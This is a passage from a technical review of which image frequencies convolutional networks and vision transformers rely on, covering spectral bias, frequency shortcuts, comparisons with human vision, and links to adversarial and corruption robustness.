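where x numbers the bands from 0 to 6. The centre frequency of the fitted band is 1.75 · 2^μ cycles per image, and its width at half its height is 2σ√(ln 4) octaves.

For the averaged human data, the band was centred at 39.6 cycles per image and was 1.00 octave wide. Earlier experiments had found about equally narrow bands for detecting gratings and reading letters. Subramanian and colleagues had expected a wider band for photographs, because real objects have features of many sizes.

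The networks' bands had similar centres, between about 24 and 56 cycles per image, but they were much wider, from 2.3 to 6.0 octaves. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width. For ResNet-50, a common 50-layer CNN, the centre was about 39 cycles, almost the same as for people, and the width was 4.0 octaves. The published curve parameters imply these thresholds:

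| Centre of the noise band (cycles per image) | Noise that reduces people to 50% | Noise that reduces ResNet-50 to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 3.5 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 7 | above 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 14 | above 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 28 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 56 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 112 | above 0.16 | 0.06 |

Noise at 14 or 112 cycles per image can make ResNet-50 fail at a strength that people easily tolerate. Even in the two frequency bands where people were most sensitive to noise, they tolerated more than twice as much as ResNet-50.

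The figure of 1.00 octaves for the width of the human band is imprecise. The curve is appreciably above zero at only two of the seven bands, and a curve 1.2 octaves wide with a lower peak would fit the points almost as well. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. ResNet-50's band is 2.8 times as wide as that average.

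The limited range of noise strengths also makes observers who tolerate more noise look more selective. A band counts as zero whenever noise of 0.16 does not reduce accuracy to 50%, so these observers will have fewer bands above zero. If ResNet-50 tolerated 2.6 times as much noise at every frequency, which would match people at 28 and 56 cycles, the same procedure would give it a width of roughly 3 octaves instead of 4. That is still well above the human width, so the difference is real but probably smaller than reported.

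### Correlations with shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues then asked whether the fitted curves predict how a network behaves in other tests. One test measures shape bias with pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either animal. Across all 76 networks, the centre, width and height of the curve together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias. Width alone explained 29%, and networks with narrower bands were more shape-biased. People had the narrowest band and the strongest shape bias, which fits this trend.

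The correlation may partly reflect differences between families of networks. Vision transformers and CNNs trained on very large photo collections were among the most shape-biased, and they differ from ordinary CNNs in many ways besides the width of their bands. The measurements are also coarse. Each band had only five possible scores, so many networks had identical curves, including ResNet-50 and its 101-layer relative.

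The other test measured adversarial robustness. Among networks trained on adversarial images to resist attacks, the same three properties explained 66% of the variance in robustness, but the relation with width was reversed. More robust networks had wider bands, which made them less like people in this respect.

This second result is based on only seven to ten adversarially trained networks, all versions of ResNet-50. Different parts of the paper give different counts. Three unrelated random variables would on average explain a third of the variance among ten networks and half of it among seven. The correlation between width and robustness also disappeared when Subramanian and colleagues used a weaker, more common attack. They suggest that even light adversarial training was enough to resist that attack, which left little difference between networks to explain. A later section discusses experiments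 that test whether frequency reliance causes robustness.

### Blurring images for newer models

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* compares the mistakes of people and networks using error consistency, which is 0 if a model and a person get the same images right and wrong no more often than chance predicts, and 1 if they agree completely. A large vision transformer trained on captioned images from the web scored 0.28. Blurring the test images using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels raised the score to 0.37, and most of the other models tested also improved. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for the filter that maximised agreement, and the result was a low-pass filter.

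This is hard to reconcile with Subramanian and colleagues' finding that people are most sensitive to noise in a band centred near 40 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of that size leaves about 15% of the amplitude at 28 cycles and 2% at 40, so it nearly erases that band.

Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. The blurring study used data from people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further processing. Human vision is less sensitive to fine detail at such short exposures, and Subramanian's participants had unlimited time. Error consistency also depends on how closely a model's accuracy matches that of people, and blurring changes the model's accuracy as well as the frequencies available to it. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering an image and adding noise to it give different results in people.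 Finally, the model in the blurring study was not a CNN, so its improvement is only indirect evidence about which frequencies CNNs use.

### Low, middle or high?

| Study | Image width (pixels) | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Bengio | 32 | Remove frequencies above 11 cycles from test images | Error rises by 18 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 | Train on low or high frequencies only | Only low-pass training carries over well to intact images |
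| Abello and colleagues | 32 | Remove one ring of the spectrum | The third and fourth of five rings matter most |
| Zhang and colleagues | 224 | Remove frequencies above or below a cut-off | Accuracy depends most on 7 to 56 cycles |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 224 | Add noise to one octave | Sensitivity peaks at 24 to 56 cycles |
| Shao and colleagues | 224 | Measure the spectrum of adversarial perturbations | Power rises towards 112 cycles |

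Image size explains some of the disagreement. Frequencies of 11 to 16 cycles per image are high for Jo and Bengio's 32-pixel photographs, but Zhang and colleagues class them as low at 224 pixels. If the objects fill a similar share of the frame, both experiments show networks using the same kind of detail. Abello and colleagues describe the frequencies that mattered most on CIFAR-10 as "mid-frequency", but these also fall within the range that Zhang and colleagues found important.

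Wang's table isn't part of this disagreement, because its networks learned from only one part of the spectrum.

The results at 224 pixels differ mainly because the studies used different methods. Filtering and noise experiments both suggest that networks rely on a broad range of frequencies around the middle of the spectrum, and to some extent on the top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles. Evidence that networks rely most on the highest frequencies comes mostly from adversarial attacks. Shao and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the highest in all eleven kinds of CNN they compared. This rise alone is weak evidence, because white noise analysed in the same way would also produce a rising curve.

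Comparisons between Shao and colleagues' networks are more informative. The group trained some CNNs to match brain activity recorded while people looked at photographs. In all of these networks, a smaller share of the perturbation power lay between 56 and 112 cycles than in an ordinary CNN. In the networks matched to later stages of the visual system, a larger share than in the ordinary CNN lay between 28 and 56 cycles, the octave in which people are most sensitive to noise.

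## Why do networks come to rely on those frequencies?

A network's weights start out random, so its preference for particular frequencies largely develops during training. A common explanation is that neural networks learn low frequencies first. Theorems and experiments support this, but most concern a different kind of frequency from the one in the previous sections.

### Two meanings of frequency

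In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of frequency. Image frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across a picture, and response frequency is how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes. They study only response frequency. If a network's response contains high frequencies, a small change to a few pixels can change its answer.

A function can be low-frequency in one sense and high-frequency in the other. For example, a linear classifier for the eight-pixel rows of the first section could have the weights 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, which form the finest grating that the row can hold. Its score for the bar is zero, and adding gratings of one, two or three cycles does not change the score. Adding a four-cycle grating of amplitude 0.1 raises the score by 0.8, and an amplitude of 0.2 raises it by 1.6. The score changes linearly, about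 as smoothly as a function can, yet it depends only on the highest image frequency.

The opposite case is a classifier that measures only the mean brightness of an image and switches its answer each time the mean rises by a hundredth. No grating affects its answer, but its response frequency is very high.

### Why gradient descent fits slow variation first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to map a single number between 0 and 1 to the sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. After training, random changes to the weights damaged the high-frequency waves most. They call the tendency to fit low frequencies first spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues call it the frequency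 principle.

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formal definition. It writes the gap between the network's function after ℓ training steps and the function that best fits the data as

f^ℓ − f* = Σ α_i^ℓ φ_i,

where the components φ_i run from slow to fast variation. Spectral bias means that the coefficients α_i shrink faster for the slower components.

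Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a network that has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = Σ a_j · tanh(w_j x + b_j).

Here x is one number, and tanh is a smooth step from −1 to 1. The mean squared error splits into one term per frequency. Each term changes the weight a_j in proportion to the error that remains at that frequency and to how much of that frequency the step contains. A smooth step contains little high frequency, and a smaller w_j reduces it further by making the step more gradual. With w_j = 1, the step contains five times as much of the frequency of sin(x) as of sin(2x). The ratio rises to 23 with w_j = 0.5 and to more than 500 with w_j = 0.25. If training starts from small weights, the early updates therefore depend mostly on errors at the target's low frequencies. Xu and colleagues prove that if the weights w_j lie within a small distance δ of zero, the lower of two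 frequencies has the larger gradient for every parameter, except in a share of cases no greater than C · exp(−c/δ), where C and c are constants.

Most image networks use rectification, which has more high-frequency content than tanh because of its sharp corner. For these networks, Rahaman and colleagues derive that the error at response frequency k shrinks at a rate of at most order 1/k. They add that fitting fast variation requires large weights, which gradient descent builds up gradually. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to general deep networks and treats the start, middle and end of training separately.

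Measuring response frequency on photographs is harder, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Xu and colleagues therefore smoothed the labels by averaging, for each training image, the labels of all the images, with more weight on those with similar pixel values. They treated this average as the slow part of the target and the remainder as the fast part. In a small CNN and in VGG16, a 16-layer CNN, the error on the slow part fell much faster. Image classifiers therefore do show spectral bias, in the sense that they first learn what similar images have in common.

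The arrangement of the data can weaken the effect. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a flower-shaped curve in a plane and trained a network to fit waves that ran along the curve. The network learned high-frequency waves more easily when the flower had more petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can rise and fall many times along a winding curve.

### From response frequency to image frequency

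*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) presents the two kinds of frequency as two versions of one principle, but the proofs of spectral bias cover only response frequency. If one linear classifier's weights form a coarse grating and another's form a fine grating, both outputs still change linearly with the input, so spectral bias gives no reason to learn one before the other.

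The spectrum of photographs does give a reason. Suppose a linear classifier has one weight w_f for each grating, starts with all weights at zero, and learns labels of +1 and −1 by gradient descent on the squared error. If the strengths of the gratings are uncorrelated across the training images, then after t steps of size η

w_f = (c_f / P_f) · (1 − exp(−η P_f t)).

P_f is the power of the grating in the training set, and c_f measures how well its strength predicts the label. The time a weight takes to reach a given share of its final value is inversely proportional to P_f. Under a 1/f² spectrum, a grating at 16 cycles per image has 1/64 of the power of one at 2 cycles, so its weight takes 64 times as long. The classifier therefore learns low image frequencies first, even though its response is linear. If every grating had the same power, all the weights would reach that share at the same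 time.

CNNs are not linear, so this is only a guide. It is consistent with *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021), which measured response frequency in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The networks showed spectral bias, and its strength depended on the low image frequencies that dominate photographs.

### What classifiers learn first

Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, studied the order in which a 50-layer CNN learned different frequencies on CIFAR-10. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they computed the gradient of the error with respect to the test images and took the gradient's spectrum. The spectrum's peak moved from low frequencies in the earliest epochs through middle frequencies to high ones after about 20 epochs, and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest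 in the first 15 epochs. They saw a similar shift on a subset of ImageNet. The gradient measures sensitivity, so the late peak does not show that the network got most of its correct answers from high frequencies.

Lin and colleagues then changed the data to find out what causes the order. In one experiment they used learned filters to strengthen the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, with either the same filters for every class or different filters for each class. In both versions, the spectrum of the early gradients resembled the new spectrum of the images. When tested only on frequencies above 12 cycles per image, networks trained with class-specific filters reached 68% accuracy and those trained with shared filters reached 16%, compared with 27% for an ordinary network. The high score is unsurprising, since a class-specific filter in effect adds the label to the image. Energy therefore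 influenced which frequencies the networks became sensitive to early on, but that sensitivity helped them classify images only when the frequencies were linked to the labels.

In another experiment, they combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of a photograph from a different class, and kept the label of the second. They then tested the network on filtered versions of ordinary photographs:

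| Cut-off r (cycles per image) | Low-pass, ordinary training | Low-pass, recombined training | High-pass, ordinary training | High-pass, recombined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 10.0% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 64.2% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 40.0% | 11.4% | 11.1% |

A CNN can evidently classify from high frequencies when the labels depend on them. Even so, the early gradients were concentrated at low frequencies, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the energy there. The linear formula alone does not predict this concentration, because a weight grows only if its grating helps to predict the label. The low frequencies did carry a little information about the label, since they always came from a wrong class and so ruled out one of the ten classes.

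Wang and colleagues trained two networks on the same CIFAR-10 images, one with the true labels and one with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The shuffled-label network needed 300 epochs to reach a comparable training accuracy. During training, they tested both networks on low-pass filtered copies of the training images. The network with true labels did better on the most heavily filtered copies, with cut-offs of 4 and 8 cycles.

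Both networks were trained on images with the same power spectrum, so energy cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that because people collected and labelled the photographs, low frequencies are more generally related to the labels, and using them reduces the error fastest early in training. Another possible explanation is response frequency. Shuffling gives similar photographs unrelated labels, so the network has to fit a function that changes abruptly from one image to the next. Such a network may change its prediction after any alteration, including low-pass filtering, whichever image frequencies it uses. Testing both networks on equally large changes in other bands would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

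*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks first learn whichever frequencies best distinguish the classes, whether low or high. The researchers built four artificial datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, the images of one class contained frequencies from only one quarter of the spectrum. An 18-layer CNN learned that class first in all four datasets, even when its images contained only the highest frequencies.

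The images of the other three classes contained low frequencies, so the network could have recognised the high-frequency class by the absence of coarse structure. The result therefore does not show that the network started with high frequencies. It also does not contradict spectral bias, which concerns response frequency.

The group also trained the network on ten ImageNet classes. The network learned hummingbirds and zebras fastest. On average, hummingbird photographs had less energy than those of the other classes at almost every frequency, and zebra photographs had more at middle and high frequencies.

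### Frequency shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. In a frequency shortcut, the cue is a small set of frequencies. To find one, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed a single frequency from all test images of a class and recorded how much the network's error increased. They repeated this for every frequency and kept the 5% whose removal increased the error most. They then removed all other frequencies from the images of all ten classes. If the network still recognised the class and also mistook many images of other classes for it, they concluded that it was using a shortcut.

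| Training of the 18-layer CNN | Class | Recognised, whole images | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other images mistaken for the class, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Ordinary | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Ordinary | Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Altered textures | Zebra | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Altered textures | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

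The zebra result is convincing, because the network recognised most zebras from a twentieth of the frequencies and mistook few other animals for them. It also classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, with high confidence. The Siamese cat result is harder to interpret, because a network that labelled every strange-looking picture "Siamese cat" would also score highly in the last two columns.

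The group next tested the networks on drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ten related classes. The test images showed horses instead of zebras, and the 18-layer network put only 3% of them in the zebra class, compared with an average of 37% correct over all ten classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues see this as a failure caused by the stripe shortcut, although a network is right not to classify a horse as a zebra.

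They also argue that a shortcut can make a network appear to generalise well when the test images happen to preserve the cue. As evidence, they report above-average accuracy on fishing vessels, which replaced container ships, and on tabby cats, which replaced Siamese cats. In their results, accuracy on fishing vessels was above average for five of six networks, but accuracy on tabby cats was above average only for the network trained on altered textures (49.1% against an average of 48.7%).

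Testing every frequency separately is too slow for the full ImageNet dataset. In *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) developed a faster search and found frequency shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to textures. Networks that relied on them could do well on new test sets that largely preserved object texture, but the shortcuts reduced accuracy on renditions, which do not preserve it. A good score on unfamiliar photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped relying on a shortcut. A later section covers the wider dispute over texture and shape.

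### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture-driven tasks

Shortcuts can also lie at the lowest frequencies. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found such shortcuts in tasks where the classes differ mainly in fine repeating patterns. Their datasets included microscope images of colorectal tissue, fabrics, and ground surfaces such as grass and leaves. They used a close relative of the Fourier transform to divide the spectrum into narrow bands, from coarse to fine, and trained 50-layer CNNs from scratch.

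They first removed one group at a time from the test images. Accuracy on the texture tasks depended mostly on a few of the lowest groups, while for CIFAR-10 it depended more evenly on the different groups. The lowest group, which contains only the image's average colour, contributed 28% for ground surfaces and 24% for tissue. The networks therefore relied heavily on overall brightness and tint, although some of the loss may have occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to them.

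Şirin and colleagues then removed the lowest groups from the training images as well and trained new networks. Because these networks were trained on the filtered images, unfamiliarity cannot affect the comparison. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on the texture tasks. For tissue it rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by only 0.6%, little more than the variation between runs. The new networks depended more evenly on a wider range of frequencies.

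For fabrics, the best result came from removing the 17 lowest frequency groups, which reach at most 8 cycles per image. The images were 224 pixels wide, so many of the remaining frequencies would count as low or middle in other studies. Removing middle or high frequencies made little difference to accuracy. The useful cues were therefore finer than overall tint and shading but did not have to be in the top octave.

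Şirin and colleagues attribute the gain to networks' tendency to rely on shading and camera effects because these are simple to learn. The way they prepared the images may also have contributed. They rescaled the pixel values separately for each filtered version of the training set, which made the remaining detail much stronger once the strong low frequencies were gone. By the linear formula above, stronger gratings take less time to learn. Removing the low frequencies without amplifying the rest could distinguish the two explanations.

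Removing the low frequencies also helped when test conditions changed. Simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut the ordinary networks' accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 70%. Removing the low frequencies from training and test images recovered up to 40%. The effect was mixed on blurred test images, because the networks trained without low frequencies depended more on the detail that blur destroys. Accuracy rose by up to 8% on photographs of objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, such as rock or water.

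Large pretrained models had the problem to different degrees. When Şirin and colleagues removed the low frequencies, the accuracy of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs, rose by up to 1.5% on ground surfaces. The accuracy of DINOv3, a much larger successor, did not change at first. The accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, fell sharply.

### Data, architecture and training

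In these experiments, the data have the largest effect on which frequencies a network relies on. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained the same 50-layer design to detect tumours in two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue, once on ordinary colour images of stained tissue and once on ten-channel infrared images. They then suppressed one octave at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. For stained tissue, 51% of the total change came from frequencies above 56 cycles per image. For infrared, more than 70% came from frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image.

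The infrared networks were 76% accurate on new patients, compared with 84% for the networks trained on stained images, although the infrared images contained the necessary information. Oh and colleagues trained another network to convert infrared images into imitations of stained ones, and a classifier trained on the imitations reached 83%. They also averaged each image into a single set of channel values, which removes all spatial detail. This lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point for infrared images and by more than 20 points for stained ones. The way an image encodes information can therefore determine which frequencies a network uses, even when the tissue and task are the same.

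Architecture has a smaller but measurable influence, as the experiments of Abello and colleagues and of Tsuzuku and Sato suggested. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* describes a more direct intervention, in which CLIP models with CNN image encoders had their rectification replaced with a smoother function and were then trained further on CIFAR-10. In the 50-layer version, sensitivity to high image frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while sensitivity to low ones barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. The 101-layer version changed in the same direction but less steadily. Making a network's response smoother can therefore shift its sensitivity towards low image frequencies in practice, even though the frequency of the response function and the frequencies in the image are independent in principle.

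Training methods also affect which frequencies a network relies on, mostly by changing the data it is trained on. Mixup trains a network on blends of two photographs, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. Lin and colleagues found that both methods increased sensitivity to middle frequencies late in training. On images containing only frequencies up to 12 cycles, Mixup raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.4%. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found that training on altered textures removed the zebra shortcut and produced the one for Siamese cats. AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of each image, weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships.

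Fridovich-Keil found that on CIFAR-10, methods that improve accuracy tend to produce networks whose output varies faster overall as the input changes, but more slowly close to the examples of each class.

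## Does frequency reliance explain robustness?

An adversarial perturbation can change a network's answer even when it is too faint for a person to see. One explanation is that the network depends on image detail that is also too faint to see. Under the 1/f rule, a disturbance large enough to change a grating at 4 cycles per image by 1% could change one at 64 cycles by 16%. A network that partly uses fine gratings to classify images would be easy to fool without anyone noticing.

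If reliance on high frequencies makes networks fragile, robust networks should rely on them less, and reducing a network's reliance on them should make it robust. Comparisons between existing networks often fit this explanation, but experiments that change which frequencies a network relies on give it much less support.

### The argument from low-pass images

Wang and colleagues formalized the idea. Let x be a photograph with the label y, x_l its low-pass version and f the network. The network is robust on x if it assigns the label y to every image within a distance ε of x. They assume that people perceive only the low frequencies, so x_l should have the same label as x. They also assume that f(x) ≠ f(x_l) for at least one photograph.

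To prove this, suppose the network classifies x correctly. Then f(x) = y, so f(x_l) ≠ y. If ε is larger than the distance between x and x_l, an attacker may choose x_l, so the network is not robust on x. It therefore can't be both accurate and robust on that photograph.

We can safely assume that some photographs change class, because low-pass filtering raised the error of Jo and Bengio's network by 18 points. The assumption about people is literally false, because people see sharp edges. But the proof only requires people to give a photograph and its filtered version the same label, which they usually do when the filter is mild.

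For a typical photograph, the condition on ε excludes attacks of the size that researchers usually study. Suppose a 32-pixel photograph has a 1/f² spectrum and a pixel standard deviation of 0.2, where black is 0 and white is 1. Frequencies above 12 cycles per image hold about 12% of its energy, so removing them changes the pixels by 0.07 (root mean square), or 18/255. At least one pixel must change by at least that much. Wang and colleagues trained their own robust network against attacks limited to 8/255.

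The argument also depends little on frequency, since the same proof works for a slightly darker copy of x, or for any other change that people ignore and the network does not. It does not show that a more accurate network must be less robust, because a different network might classify both x and x_l correctly. The network that Jo and Bengio trained on three kinds of image came close to doing so. Accuracy and robustness have to conflict only if some photographs can be classified from their high frequencies and in no other way.

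Wang and colleagues also tried to make a network robust by reducing its response to fine detail. A kernel whose neighbouring weights are similar passes little high-frequency content, so they smoothed the first-layer kernels by adding to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours, without retraining the network. They compared this with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), and random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

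| Network (CIFAR-10) | Intact images | Attacks up to 0.03 | Attacks up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed kernels | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed kernels | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on intact images by 22 points and left it worse than guessing under attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on intact images by 15 points and brought accuracy under the weaker attack to 40.3%. Part of the drop from smoothing must come from the later layers, which were never trained on the inputs it produces. Adversarially trained networks do have smoother first-layer kernels, but Wang and colleagues concede that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust.

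### Noise, blur and fog

Images can also be corrupted without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C is a test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Random noise is strong at high frequencies compared with a photograph, and blur mostly alters high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low ones. Yin and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to compare an ordinary network with one trained on noisy images, one trained adversarially, and one trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an algorithm chose to raise accuracy on clean photographs.

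| Test images | Ordinary | Trained with noise | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 25 points on noisy images but lowered it by 18 points on foggy images and 25 on images with reduced contrast. Adversarial training had a similar effect on noise and fog. It lowered accuracy less on reduced-contrast images than on clean ones, so the contrast result is weak evidence of a special weakness at low frequencies.

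Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by a shift in reliance: both kinds of training teach the network to ignore high frequencies and lean more on low ones. The linear classifier from the previous section behaves in roughly this way. After long training, its weight for a grating of frequency f is c_f / P_f. If the training images also contain noise with the same power N at every frequency, the weight becomes

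w_f = c_f / (P_f + N).

If N equals the photographs' power at 8 cycles per image and that power falls as 1/f², the weight at 2 cycles keeps 94% of its size and the weight at 16 cycles keeps 20%. If coarse and fine gratings carry some of the same evidence, the classifier may also increase its low-frequency weights to compensate.

Yin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training a network with a fixed filter applied to its input. On ImageNet, a low-pass filter raised accuracy on defocused images from 50.2% to 58.0% and lowered it on foggy ones from 57.2% to 40.3%. A mild high-pass filter did the reverse, lowering accuracy on defocused images to 44.1% and raising it on foggy ones to 64.6%. Changing the available frequencies therefore changes which corruptions a network is robust to.

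A network can gain one kind of robustness without giving up another. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption in the table, and on clean images too. Training on noise that matches the spectrum of a corruption does not guarantee protection against that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency gratings but less accurate on real fog, scoring 46.3% at the highest severity, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs concentrate their energy at low frequencies. Fog noise also lacks the phase structure of real fog, which is not part of the power spectrum.

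A network that ignores high frequencies loses usable information. Yin and colleagues' high-pass networks correctly classified more than half of the ImageNet photographs using only high frequencies. Networks restricted to low frequencies exceeded 30% accuracy on images that looked like simple blobs of colour. Accuracy still fell much faster when the researchers removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

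Adversarial attacks also do not depend on high frequencies. The heat maps of Yin and colleagues show an ordinary network making errors in response to gratings at nearly all frequencies except the very lowest. They therefore expect an attacker restricted to low frequencies to succeed easily. This would explain why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence. Adversarial training moved the perturbations towards low frequencies but did not eliminate them. Before such training, the perturbations' frequency content also depends on the data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses Fourier spectra to show that perturbations for an ordinary transformer had a smaller high-frequency share on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

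Some later work infers frequency reliance from robustness, which makes the explanation circular. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), a vision transformer trained first on low-frequency images became more robust to fog, frost and changes in brightness and contrast. The paper takes this as evidence that the network relied more on high frequencies. It may have, but a separate measurement would have to confirm this before reliance could explain the robustness.

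### Forty-eight versions of one network

Comparisons between networks can be misleading when their designs differ. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) therefore compared 48 networks with the same 50-layer architecture, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They measured three properties in which networks differ from people: shape bias, the ability to classify low-pass and high-pass images, and the frequency band in which noise disrupts recognition. For the filtered images, they divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on intact photographs and averaged the results over four cut-offs.

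They then correlated these properties with four kinds of performance. The table gives rank correlations over all 48 networks. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Property | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult photographs | Sketches, renditions and stylised images | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | none | 0.47 |
| Accuracy kept on low-pass images | none | none | 0.29 | 0.73 |
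| Accuracy kept on high-pass images | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Width of the noise-sensitive band | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |

No property is associated with better performance in all four columns. The last column combines adversarially trained networks with other networks, which weakens its apparent support for the idea that low frequencies make networks robust. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust to attacks and can barely classify high-pass images. Among the other networks, however, high-pass accuracy correlated positively with adversarial robustness (0.53). Within the adversarially trained group, low-pass accuracy did not correlate significantly with robustness, because robustness first rose and then fell as low-pass accuracy increased. The width of the noise-sensitive band correlated with robustness in this group (0.65) but not among the other networks.

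Gavrikov and Keuper were surprised that a slight ability to recognise images from their high frequencies was associated with better performance in every setting except under adversarial attack. The gains levelled off quickly, and even the best network recognised an average of only 9% of the high-pass images. They warn that shortcuts in the datasets could produce the same pattern, although they think it unlikely that such different test sets all share the same shortcuts.

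The properties also did not always vary together. Low-pass accuracy and shape bias correlated at 0.66, but a network trained on images with scrambled textures had a higher shape bias than the ordinary network (0.81 versus 0.21) and kept less of its accuracy on low-pass images (56% versus 63%).

Gavrikov and Keuper stress that their data can neither prove nor rule out causation. Their adversarially trained networks shared nearly all their training settings, which makes strong correlations within that group easier to obtain. Testing for causation requires changing a network's frequency reliance and measuring whether its robustness also changes.

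### Networks guided by brain recordings

Networks trained to imitate brain activity are a good test of whether frequency reliance explains robustness, because they are more robust than ordinary networks without training on attacked images. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that these networks inherit a preference for low frequencies from the brain.

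Li and colleagues trained one network to classify grey CIFAR-10 images while also matching how similarly mouse visual cortex responded to different images. An attacker had to change an image by 3.1/255 on average to fool this network, compared with 1.3/255 for an ordinary one. They then made hybrid images by combining the frequencies below a cutoff from one photograph with those above it from another. As the cutoff rose, the ordinary network switched from the high-frequency photograph's class to the low-frequency photograph's class at about 8.4 cycles per image. The mouse-guided network switched at 5.9, so it needed less of the low-frequency photograph. The switch point shifted less in a network guided by monkey recordings.

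They also blurred every image before it entered an ordinary network, which made the network more robust. This intervenes on frequency content, as a causal test requires, but a fixed blur also changes the gradients that an attack algorithm follows, so some of the gain may come from hampering the attack. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, the units of robust networks preferred frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex. This agrees with the mouse result, but it is also a correlation.

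Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) built the most systematic set of brain-guided networks in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. They trained seven 18-layer CNNs to classify photographs and predict human brain responses at the same time. Each network predicted responses from a different region of the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition. Brain scans of people looking at photographs provided the measured responses, but covered too few images for training, so another network learned to predict the responses and supplied them for the remaining images.

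The network was more robust the later its guiding region was in the pathway. Control networks guided by random signals, or by responses to the wrong images, were no more robust than an ordinary network, so the extra training task alone does not explain the gain.

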